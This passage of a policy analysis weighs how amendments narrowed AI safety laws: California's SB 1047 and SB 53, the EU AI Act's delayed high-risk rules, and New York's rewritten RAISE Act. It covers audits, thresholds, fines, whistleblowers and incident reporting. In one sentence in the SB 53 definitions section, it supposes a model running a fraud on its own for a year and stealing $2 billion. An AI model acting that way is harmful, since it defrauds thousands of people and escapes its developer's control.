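Narrowing the exemption for publicly accessible information also increased protection, because the exemption no longer excused a model's expert synthesis of obscure papers. These changes would have helped outsiders notice a weak or missing plan but would not have restored the fine for it, so the increase in transparency and the loss of fines need separate labels.

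### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

On 23 July, Anthropic asked Wicks, the appropriations chair, to replace most enforcement before harm with deterrence. Companies would have to write and publish safety plans, but the state would not decide what went into them. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic argued that this would reward companies for preventing disasters without making the state guess which precautions worked.

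| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Consider the quality of a company's plan when judging reasonable care | Granted |
| Publish a redacted plan and keep the full copy | Granted |
| Remove perjury and uniform pricing | Granted |
| Remove the catch-22 about outside testing | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency only raise the threshold for covered models | Division abolished, but the agency also got power over guidance and audits |
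| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Fines limited further, but injunctions available for any violation |
| Ask for less precise and reproducible tests | Later deadline, but tests still reproducible |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million only |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Explicit references to deletion removed, with no mention of secure storage |
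| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Catch-all kept, with an exemption only for strict conflicts with federal contracts |
| Remove cloud providers' checks on customers | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees reporting false statements or breaches of the plan | Refused, though contractors could use the developer's reporting process |
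| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Refused |

Some of the partial refusals were important. For a $1 billion model, Anthropic's formula would have put the fine-tuning threshold at $100 million, ten times the figure in the bill. The final text still specified what a safety plan had to cover. It also kept the audits for "reasonable care" that worried Anthropic, although the company told Newsom in August that it did not expect them to cause unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred.

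Critics who blamed the amendments on Anthropic were therefore right about the source of many changes, but the company did not get the bill it wanted. The changes did not satisfy other opponents either. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added "flexibility and clarity" but told the Assembly speaker that the way the bill worked still had substantial problems.

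### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by size and cost, mainly because smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He did not complain about perjury, early fines or liability for other people's misuse.

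The August amendments fixed neither problem, and the $10 million threshold made the first slightly worse by excluding more of the cheaper modifications, some of which could be dangerous. To satisfy him, Wiener would have had to either cover some smaller models, which the startups and open-source developers he was trying to reassure would have hated, or write a different bill that regulated particular uses of AI.

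Newsom also wanted an adaptable framework based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. The final text partly met these aims. The Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, and its safety guidance would have had to be consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, whose work Newsom praised. But the July text had already provided for annual updates, so the amendments added little.

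The amendments removed most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm, but Newsom's message said that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". If he meant that, removing those fines did not help persuade him to sign the bill.

Wiener had little information about Newsom's position when he made these concessions. In August, a spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (2024) only that the governor would evaluate the bill on its merits if it reached him. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), the senator would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the text. He also complained that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

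The concessions still moved Anthropic from refusing its support to cautious approval, and they may have helped in the Assembly, which passed the bill 48 to 16. They did not widen support in the Senate. Senators had approved an earlier version 32 to 1, but according to FastDemocracy they accepted the Assembly's amendments by only 30 to 9. Opposition had grown over the summer, so the Senate vote might have been closer without the changes.

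Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not be his real ones, since he later signed SB 53, which also selects models and companies by size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047, focusing on transparency and setting no particular standard for safety plans.

One explanation is that Newsom mainly objected to SB 1047's duty of care, in which case he would have wanted much larger concessions than Wiener made. Another is that the expert group he convened after the veto gave him the evidence he had asked for. Either way, the August package was unlikely to win his signature, and giving up early fines did not gain his support.

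### Postponing a duty in the EU

Legislators can also delay a duty that companies aren't yet able to carry out. The EU did this in 2026 with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

When the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, one of its main reasons was that the technical standards were late. This was a real defect, because under the AI Act a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, each company must decide for itself what counts as adequate risk management or accuracy. But the standards are voluntary, and the act lets the Commission issue its own specifications if they don't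 arrive, so compliance was difficult and uncertain but not impossible.

The Commission's original proposal tied the delay quite closely to the missing standards. The rules would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or twelve months after for regulated products, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. The law the EU adopted starts the rules on those latest dates, regardless of when the standards are ready. If the standards arrive early, companies will get extra time that the wait for standards doesn't justify, and if they arrive late, the duties will start without them. Fixed dates do make planning easier, but that is a different reason from the lack of standards.

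The delay also covers duties that hardly depend on technical standards. For example, an employer must tell its workers before using a high-risk system on them, which it could do in a brief notice. The EU could have kept the original date for that duty.

Some of the lost protection is also permanent. The AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but under the new one it may never have to. The delay was a fix for duties that need standards, though the EU could have still covered products sold during the delay by requiring them to comply once the standards were ready. For duties that don't need them, such as telling workers, the delay was a loss of protection (moderate confidence).

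## Checking whether other rules fill the gap an amendment leaves

An amendment can delete a clause without costing anyone protection if another rule already does the same job. Such a rule is a backstop, and people who defend a deletion often mention one without checking what it covers. Four questions are enough to check it:

1. Does it bind the same companies, or protect the same workers?
2. Does it cover the same conduct?
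3. Does it apply as early?
4. Can someone find out about a breach and act on it?

Stealing a model's weights is already a crime, for example, but that law applies to the thief. It doesn't require the developer to report the theft to the state, so it can't replace a reporting duty. Someone the thief injures might be able to sue a careless developer, but the lawsuit would come too late to serve as a warning.

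As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a similar check. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, but only if the federal rule addresses catastrophic risk and is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal rule must tell the office, and breaking that rule then counts as breaking the state law. If the federal rule later stops qualifying, the office must withdraw its approval.

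### The thirteen changes to SB 53

In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways SB 53 had narrowed since the committee passed it in July. It gave one reason for all of them, "to address opposition concerns", without identifying a defect in the bill. The reasons in the table therefore come mainly from the opponents' letters and the committee's July analysis. A letter shows that someone raised an objection, but the objection may not have caused the change.

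| Change | Reason on record | Backstop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 dropped | Too few qualified auditors | Whistleblowers and the attorney general, without an auditor's access | Loss |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties raised from $100 million to $500 million | None for the new figure | Basic duties for smaller developers, but no fines under the act | Loss |
| Models below 10^26 operations excluded | The bill should target risk, not every large model | Safety staff can still report dangers from smaller models | Loss, partly covered |
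| Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer replaced by yearly recommendations | The legislature should decide whom the law covers | The legislature can act on the recommendations | Loss, partly covered |
| Definitions narrowed and merged | Overlapping, confusing terms | None for harm spread over several incidents | Part fix, part loss |
| New exemptions for public information, falls in share value and lawful federal activity | The law should cover only risks that AI adds | A federal whistleblower law covers some military work | Two fixes and a probable loss |
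| Safety protocols recast as simpler "frameworks" | Published detail could help attackers | Companies' voluntary disclosures | Part fix, part loss |
| Some incidents reportable only after harm | None for requiring an injury | None for stolen weights | Loss for stolen weights |
| Good-faith exemption for false statements | The ban had no intent standard | None needed | Fix |
| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | None specific | Lawsuits by victims, after harm | Loss for the worst repeat violations, gain for most others |
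| Contractors removed from whistleblower protection | Abuse, and confusion over who is an employee | None for most contractors | Loss |
| Local rules on catastrophic risk barred | None specific | SB 53 itself | Removes a possible backstop |
| Internal-use risk assessments no longer published | Security | Confidential summaries sent to the state | Loss, partly covered |

None of the backstops for a lost protection passes all four checks, though several fill part of the gap.

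### Audits

Each year from 2030, an independent auditor would have checked whether a large developer had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge compliance. The auditor would have seen all the relevant records, and the attorney general would have received a summary.

The objection to audits had some basis. In July the committee recorded concerns that the field had few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. But it had already responded by postponing the audits until 2030, and nobody seems to have explained why four years was too short. A longer delay would have been a narrower change than removing the audits.

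The enacted law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose how much outsiders helped assess each new model. A developer can comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. The attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but first has to learn about the breach, probably from an employee. Each company writes its own framework, and nobody has to check whether it is clear enough to enforce, which is a serious gap. But no audit would have taken place before 2030, so the legislature has time to restore the audit requirement before the public loses anything.

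### Which developers and models the law covers

Under the July version of SB 53, a developer that had trained a frontier model and earned $200 million a year would have had all the bill's duties. Under the enacted law, it must publish a short report with facts such as a new model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to publish or follow a safety framework, and SB 53's fines don't apply to it. California's Unfair Competition Law may fill a little of this gap. It lets the attorney general seek court orders and fines of up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful business practices, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws.

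This gap may have affected xAI. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, counted only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI was above the $500 million threshold. If xAI's revenue was over $100 million, the higher threshold exempted it from having to publish a framework.

Other edits to the coverage rules widened the law. The law gives startups the basic duties. It also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a subsidiary with few sales of its own can't escape the full duties if its parent company is large. The July text counted only the developer's own revenue.

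The trade groups' complaint that SB 53 left out small firms with powerful models is a good argument against revenue thresholds of any size. They cited the expert group Newsom convened, which shared this concern and also warned that such thresholds could catch large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. The legislature partly agreed, writing in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

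On this argument, raising the revenue threshold to $500 million was a move in the wrong direction. Duties could instead depend on what a model can do, but a developer knows its revenue and can't be sure of a model's capabilities before training it. As a modest compromise, the July text required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal promptly after finding that less wealthy developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted law doesn't include this duty, and the committee's list of thirteen changes doesn't mention its removal.

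The opponents had a reasonable point about the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered. They argued that the attorney general lacked technical expertise and that elected legislators should make major policy decisions. The July text already restricted the power to well-resourced frontier developers and required consultation, but it still let one official change the law's reach without a vote.

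The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations replaced this power. They are an improvement in one respect because, as the trade groups pointed out, the attorney general never had to review anything. The recommendations also cover the definition of a frontier model. But each update needs a new bill, which may take a year or fail. If training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in the meantime. The legislature could have let the department update the definitions itself, subject to a legislative veto.

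Excluding smaller models had a similar effect. The July version of the bill required a large developer's safety plan to cover all its general-purpose models, but the developer could leave out those that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it chose them. The opponents disliked having to justify these exclusions, though the explanation could have been short. The law now automatically excludes every model below the threshold, even one that turns out to be unusually good at designing pathogens. A model fine-tuned from a frontier model is usually still covered, because the law also counts the original training toward the threshold.

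The whistleblower chapter partly fills this gap because it applies to a frontier developer's foundation models of any size. An employee in a safety role can therefore still warn the state about a dangerous smaller model, but that depends on the employee deciding to take a personal risk rather than on the company carrying out a routine duty.

### The penalty cut that was mostly an increase

The cut from $10 million to $1 million may not be the largest reduction on the list, because the higher figure applied to very few violations. The committee's July amendments had set several tiers, which the enacted law replaced with a single maximum.

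| Violation by a large developer | July maximum | Enacted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing, with no such risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, but creating such a risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and creating such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
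| Knowing and creating such a risk, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine rose tenfold, to $1 million, for a company that deliberately refuses to publish its framework but creates no material risk by doing so. The law requires the fine to reflect the violation's severity, so a late document should draw a fine far below $1 million. Even so, the trade groups complained in September that a company could face that fine for a paperwork error and had no right to correct it first.

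The old maximum applied to a company that knowingly endangered people more than once. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $10 million is 2% of a year's sales and $1 million is 0.2%. Victims could still sue such a company, and the size of their claims may matter more to it than either fine, but they could sue only after the danger had hurt someone. The legislature could have combined the higher maximum for ordinary violations with the old one for dangerous repeat violations.

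The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the law "slashed" fines for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million. That is accurate for repeat violations but leaves out the increases.

### Exemptions, definitions and local rules

Two of the new exemptions look like fixes. The exemption for publicly available information follows the expert group's advice to concentrate on the risks that AI adds. A model that turns scattered papers into a usable weapon recipe is still covered, because no similar recipe is public. The other exemption excludes a fall in share value from property damage. Without it, an embarrassing product launch that cut a company's market value by $1 billion might have counted as part of a catastrophe.

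The exemption for lawful federal activity is harder to defend. The July text already gave way to federal law, and to federal contracts that strictly conflicted with it. Nobody seems to have identified a problem those clauses left unsolved. The Public Press warned that employees would have no protection if they raised concerns about a federal agency accidentally killing people with an out-of-control AI system. A federal statute protects defense contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That covers some of these employees, but it doesn't require a developer to assess the risk in its framework.

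The trade groups had complained that the bill's three overlapping terms for danger were confusing, and merging two of them was a sensible fix. But the text of 8 July also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted law requires a single incident. LawAI notes that this requirement could exclude a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate events at different times. If a model ran a fraud on its own for a year and stole $2 billion from thousands of people, that would fit the earlier wording well but probably not the enacted wording. Fraud would still be a crime, but criminal law doesn't require developers to plan for this risk.

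SB 53's ban on local rules blocks local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't narrow what SB 53 itself covers, and general local laws, such as fire codes, still apply. A single state rule is also easier for companies to follow. But the ban makes it harder to replace other protections cut from the bill, because a city like San Francisco can't require the audits that the state dropped.

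### What the public can no longer read

A model may pose serious risks before its release, while the developer is using it internally. Under the July text, large developers would have published their assessments of these risks on a schedule they set. Now they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

This backstop covers the same risks, and a quarterly summary may well arrive sooner than a published assessment would have. But while the law requires the office to review incident reports and publish yearly statistics about them, it doesn't require either for the internal-use summaries, so a worrying one could go unread. The law also exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to staff with a specific need to know, so outside researchers would never see them. LawAI adds that the office has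 no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

As opponents warned, a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the July text already let developers redact anything that threatened cybersecurity, public safety or trade secrets. The state could have received the full assessment while the public read a redacted one.

The change from safety protocols to frameworks raised the same issue. The July text asked for "specific detail" about matters such as cybersecurity. The trade groups compared this to a bank publishing the locations of its cameras, and asking for less detail there was reasonable. But the legislature also removed items that would be of little use to an attacker, including a company's reasons for releasing a model and the amount of access it gave outside testers. Some companies may publish these anyway, and the law encourages disclosures that match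 industry best practice, but that encouragement is unenforceable.

In July, the bill required large developers to write, implement and publish a safety plan. The new version did add an important duty. By 2 September, according to the committee's floor analysis, developers also had to comply with their plans. The enacted law keeps that duty and lets the attorney general fine a large developer that breaks its plan.

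### Whistleblowers

The July bill protected people who reported a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. It defined "employee" as a person who performs services for an employer, including corporate officers, board members, and contractors and unpaid advisers whose work involved catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, listed protection for "employees and contractors" among the bill's main features.

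The enacted law gives this special protection only to employees in safety roles, whom it calls "covered employees". The committee's list includes the removal of contractors but not the restriction to safety roles, which affects far more of a company's own staff.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code still protects those other employees. It covers every industry and forbids retaliation against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that an employer has broken the law and reports it to a government agency or a suitable person at work. SB 53 explicitly preserves this protection for employees outside safety roles, including when they report violations of SB 53 itself. Because a large developer must now comply with its own framework, any employee can report a broken promise in the framework as a violation.

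Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone with biological weapons, and an engineer on the advertising team learns that the company skipped the test. She isn't a covered employee, but section 1102.5 protects her if she tells the attorney general. LawAI reads the law the same way and adds that she could also report a false public statement about safety or a failure to disclose a critical incident.

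The table shows the results for three people who work with a large developer's models. The July text would have protected all three in both situations, as long as the danger was catastrophic.

| Person | The company breaks its own framework | The danger breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee in a safety role | Protected | Protected if the danger is catastrophic |
| Other employee | Protected by section 1102.5 | Usually not protected |
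| Contract red-teamer | Usually not protected | Usually not protected |

The whistleblower rules fill much of the gap for ordinary employees, but how much depends on what the company writes in its framework. Employees can report a company for skipping a particular test it promised, but if the framework promises to test only "where appropriate", skipping a test may not violate anything. The dropped audits would have identified vague promises like this. Developers below $500 million in revenue don't need a framework at all, so the higher revenue threshold also weakened the whistleblower rules by leaving these developers' employees with fewer violations to report.

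An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask for a court order, which may deter a company. But LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum for other violations. The law doesn't expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. It is also unclear which employees the law covers. LawAI thinks it could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team, so employees have to guess whether they are covered before speaking up.

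Contractors have almost no other protection, because section 1102.5 covers only employees. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

The trade groups had two main objections to the July wording. They feared abuse that could expose trade secrets or damage a company's reputation, and they said that calling contractors "employees" could later cause confusion about their legal status. To solve the second problem, they proposed a new term, "covered person", that would include employees and contractors. The legislature removed contractors instead, which gave up more protection than the second objection required.

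The same groups later argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers. Besides the general rule on reporting violations, they cited a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Code section is about hazards at work, so it wouldn't obviously cover a model that endangers the public. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time.

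The Public Press was right that the amendments narrowed the protection considerably, and it reported the regrets of two early supporters of the bill, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy. But it went too far in saying that employees have protection only if a problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. The definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires harm, determines which employees have the special protection, not what they can report. A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and any violation of the act whether or not it has caused harm. The paper also didn't discuss section 1102.5, so it overstated how much other employees had lost.

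Wiener told the paper he thought the law protected people both before and after harm, and it does. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that an employee would have to predict the future to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof, but the danger must still meet the law's threshold for a catastrophe. LawAI expects this threshold to discourage people from coming forward, since nobody can estimate casualties or damage with much confidence.

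Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower protection. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that the group took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. This is a fair reason to limit who can report a danger that breaks no law, because such dangers are difficult to judge and safety staff are best placed to judge them.

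It is a weaker reason to exclude contract red-teamers, who do the same work. The July bill protected reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or the company itself, but not leaks to newspapers, and it exempted the state's copies from public records requests, so the risk to trade secrets was limited. Other rules filled much of the gap left by restricting ordinary employees, but almost none of the gap left by removing contractors.

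Whistleblowers would lose less protection in New York if a bill left them to existing law. LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken and only one person is at risk. According to the Public Press, the RAISE Act relies on that law to protect employees of AI companies.

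### How the starting text changes the verdict

These verdicts mostly compare the enacted law with the bill as amended by the committee in July. That is the right comparison for judging the changes on the list, but the bill Wiener first introduced was much smaller. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described it in March as a slimmed-down version of SB 1047, with whistleblower protections and a public computing platform. The July amendments added the requirements for safety plans and incident reports.

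The enacted law is a large improvement on the March bill in almost every respect. The main exception is whistleblower protection. The Public Press reports that early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, so the enacted law's narrower coverage is a loss even when the baseline is the March bill rather than the July text.

Using the 8 July text as the baseline gives a third result. That text didn't require audits, so removing them later did not weaken the bill relative to it. It had no revenue threshold either, so even the $100 million threshold narrowed the bill. But its casualty threshold for a catastrophe was still 100. The cut to 50 widened the bill, and a comparison that starts after the committee's amendments misses that change.

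A sponsor can also add clauses to bargain them away, which makes the list of losses longer without changing the final law. There is no evidence in the record that Wiener did this. But someone deciding whether SB 53 was worth passing should compare it with having no law, and consider the thirteen changes only when asking whether it could have been better.

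## Judging a complete rewrite agreed to secure a signature

Each of the thirteen changes to SB 53 altered an identifiable part of the bill, so a reader could compare the wording before and after. A reader can't do this with New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, which repeals everything the legislature passed in June 2025 and replaces it with a text more than twice as long.

A program that compares the two texts will mark every old line as deleted and every new line as added. Section numbers don't help either, because section 1422 set the penalties in the old act and covers incident reports in the new one. The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions borrowed from California matched that state's text by about 95%. That figure shows where the words came from, but not which protections New York lost.

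It is more useful to compare what the two laws do:

1. List the old law's functions, such as deciding whom it covers, giving them duties, letting officials check and punishing a breach.
2. For each function, search the whole new text for a provision that does the same job, even under another name.
3. List the functions that only the new law has.
4. Put each function that shrank or vanished through the usual questions about defects, narrower cures and backstops.

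The list has to start from the right version of the old law, and lawyers have made mistakes about what that version contained. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped an annual independent audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists the audit as part of the law. But the text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither provision. MultiState explains that legislators had removed both in an earlier round of amendments, so while those changes may have been losses, Governor Hochul's rewrite did not cause them.

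### The RAISE Act in three versions

| Function | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's first proposal, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop dangerous releases | Ban on deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Make developers manage risk | A safety "protocol" that would appropriately reduce the risk | A "framework" describing the developer's approach | A framework describing in detail how the developer handles ten subjects, with a duty to comply |
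| Decide who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the first proposal |
| Let officials check | Nearly unredacted protocol on request, and test records that outsiders could repeat | Risk summaries every three months | Risk summaries every three months |
| Warn the state of incidents | Within 72 hours, including some warning signs | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | Within 72 hours, mostly after harm |
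| Punish breaches | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, plus injunctions | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, with no injunction clause |
| Run the system | Existing agencies | No new office reported | A new office that can make rules and charge developers fees |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

The details of the first proposal come from journalists. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) relied on a draft shared with the outlet, and Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* relied on two people who had read the governor's edits. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirms that the proposal closely followed California's law.

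### Testing the complaint about specificity

Hochul's stated reason, in her signing memo, was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). If that was the problem, more precise wording would have fixed it.

Her complaint is strongest against the ban on risky releases, because the old act never defined an "unreasonable" risk. WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists called the ban vague and warned it could stifle innovation. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. The attorney general would have had to persuade a judge, but a company planning a release can't wait for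 a ruling, and a wrong guess could have cost it $10 million.

The legislature could have made the ban more precise. Assemblymember Bores told WRVO that companies shouldn't release a model if "their own testing" shows an unreasonable risk. The bill's ban was broader because it did not depend on the company's tests. An amendment could have adopted Bores's version, for example by banning developers from releasing a model that crosses a danger threshold in their own plan until the promised safeguards are ready. Or the new office could have defined "unreasonable risk" in regulations, though that would have given the executive branch even more of the power that worried the Reason Foundation.

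Removing the ban was a loss (high confidence). The amended law replaces only a small part of it. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so it has to keep any promise it makes there not to release a dangerous model. But the law doesn't require that promise, and a developer can change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish its reasons. The old ban also covered a company's own use of a model, except for development, testing and legal compliance.

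The change from protocols to frameworks is more mixed. Dayen, writing in The American Prospect about the first proposal, described the change as replacing a plan that companies had to follow with an account of their general approach. The new name matters less than that description suggests, since the amended law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". It also expressly requires developers to comply with the framework, while the old act only required them to "implement" a protocol. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators negotiated two stricter words into this section, so that developers must say how they "handle" risks, not how they "approach" them, and must do so in "detail". The list of ten subjects addresses Hochul's complaint well.

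However, the old protocol also had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", and developers had to put appropriate safeguards in place. Under the amended law, a developer can comply by describing weak safeguards in detail and then following them. "Appropriate" is vague, but the sponsors had a more precise draft. The version that the New York State Senate printed in March 2025 required a protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Legislators dropped that clause before the vote. Restoring it would have made protocols easier to enforce, though it wouldn't have settled how much protection was enough. Dropping the "appropriate" standard altogether was probably a loss (moderate confidence).

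The coverage changes weakened the bill overall. The old test of $100 million in computing costs was as precise as the new test of $500 million in revenue, so a lack of specificity does not explain the change. Revenue is easier for outsiders to verify, but a revenue test, like the one in SB 53, leaves out powerful developers that earn little. The amendment also removed coverage of distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Lapowsky reports that the deleted clause was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. As in California, every frontier developer now has some basic duties, even if training cost less than $100 million, but the main penalties apply only to the large ones.

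The cut in fines has even less to do with specificity. A $10 million maximum is no vaguer than a $1 million one, and precise duties make high fines easier to justify. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from 6% of that revenue to 0.6%. The amended act also no longer provides for injunctions. The attorney general can still use New York's Executive Law to ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business, but this is only a partial backstop because releasing a risky model is no longer illegal in itself. Both changes weakened the act (high confidence).

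The new act also weakens the state's right to inspect a developer's plans. The old act let officials read the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Under the new one, developers must keep the redacted material for five years but have no general duty to show it to anyone. They also no longer have to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, one of the old act's more specific duties.

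The rewrite kept the 72-hour deadline but added California's injury requirement. Hochul wrote in her memo that the 72 hours would start when a company determined that an incident had occurred, which might have let a slow company delay the start. The amended law is better than that description, because the 72 hours can also start when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one occurred. Hochul also promised in the memo that reports about models modified by outsiders could explain the limits of the developer's knowledge. That clarification would have been useful, but it isn't in the amendment published by the New York State Senate.

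The new office, within the Department of Financial Services, is an improvement because it can issue rules that explain the duties more specifically. It can also add reporting requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency", which might let it require companies to report stolen model weights immediately. This would fill one of the largest gaps in the law, but the office doesn't have to do it.

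Setting up an office takes time, which justifies part of the delay from March 2026 to January 2027. But New York could have kept the March date for publishing frameworks, because large developers already had to publish very similar ones in California. The delay was a small loss, since California's law covered the largest companies in the meantime.

### The case for matching California

Hochul also argued for consistency between states, a reason that didn't depend on any defect in the bill. Government Technology quotes her as saying that the law creates "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The industry group Tech:NYC similarly told WRVO before the signing that two matching laws would amount to a national standard.

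Phillips-Robins and Singer's *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026) explains that companies can use largely the same documents in both states, which weakens the claim that state laws will overwhelm them with conflicting rules. Matching California may also make the law less of a federal target. A leaked draft of President Trump's December order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it. WRVO reported that Hochul acknowledged the order had factored into her decision. If matching California makes the law more likely to survive, the rewrite is worth more than its wording suggests. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both states' laws could still conflict with federal efforts.

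This is a good argument for using the same definitions and the same list of subjects in a framework, but a poor one for lower fines, because a company that obeys the law does the same work whether the maximum is $1 million or $10 million. It doesn't justify removing official access to existing documents either, since handing over a file takes little work. The laws also did not have to be identical, since in the final deal New York kept a shorter deadline and added ownership disclosures, fees and higher fines for repeat violations.

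Copying another state's law also adds less protection than passing a new one. Lapowsky notes that the large developers already had to obey SB 53, so an exact copy would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish them too. One of her sources saw little difference between signing the first proposal and a veto. That slightly overstates the case, because a second enforcer is useful if California's officials don't enforce SB 53 or its legislature weakens it.

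### Was the deal a reasonable concession?

Whether the sponsors were right to accept these losses depends on what would have happened if they had refused.

A veto seems to have been a serious possibility. City & State's three sources said in December that one appeared likely if the complete rewrite was Hochul's final offer, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law. A source told Lapowsky that Hochul's message was "Take it or leave it". Hochul vetoed a health privacy bill that organizations had criticized as unworkable in the same period, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*.

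But these sources described a standoff over her first proposal, and she later made concessions. Her spokesperson never publicly threatened a veto. She was running for reelection, and polls cited by the Public Press put support for the RAISE Act at 84% of New Yorkers. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, helped organize a letter to her from more than 150 parents. A veto eight days after Trump's order might also have looked like giving in to him. Judging the rewrite depends on how likely she was to veto the bill if the sponsors had rejected the final deal, and nobody has published evidence of that.

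Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Count only the protection that New York adds to California's law, and suppose the June bill was worth 100 units and the final deal 40. If the sponsors had held out and Hochul had given way, they might have won a better deal worth 70. If she had vetoed the bill, they could have tried again the next year, with a small chance of success worth 10. Holding out is then worth:

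*70 × (1 − probability of a veto) + 10 × probability of a veto*

With a 20% chance of a veto, holding out is worth 58 units, so accepting a deal worth 40 is a mistake. With an 80% chance, holding out is worth only 22, and the deal is much better. The two options are equal at 50%, but changing the other guesses moves that point considerably.

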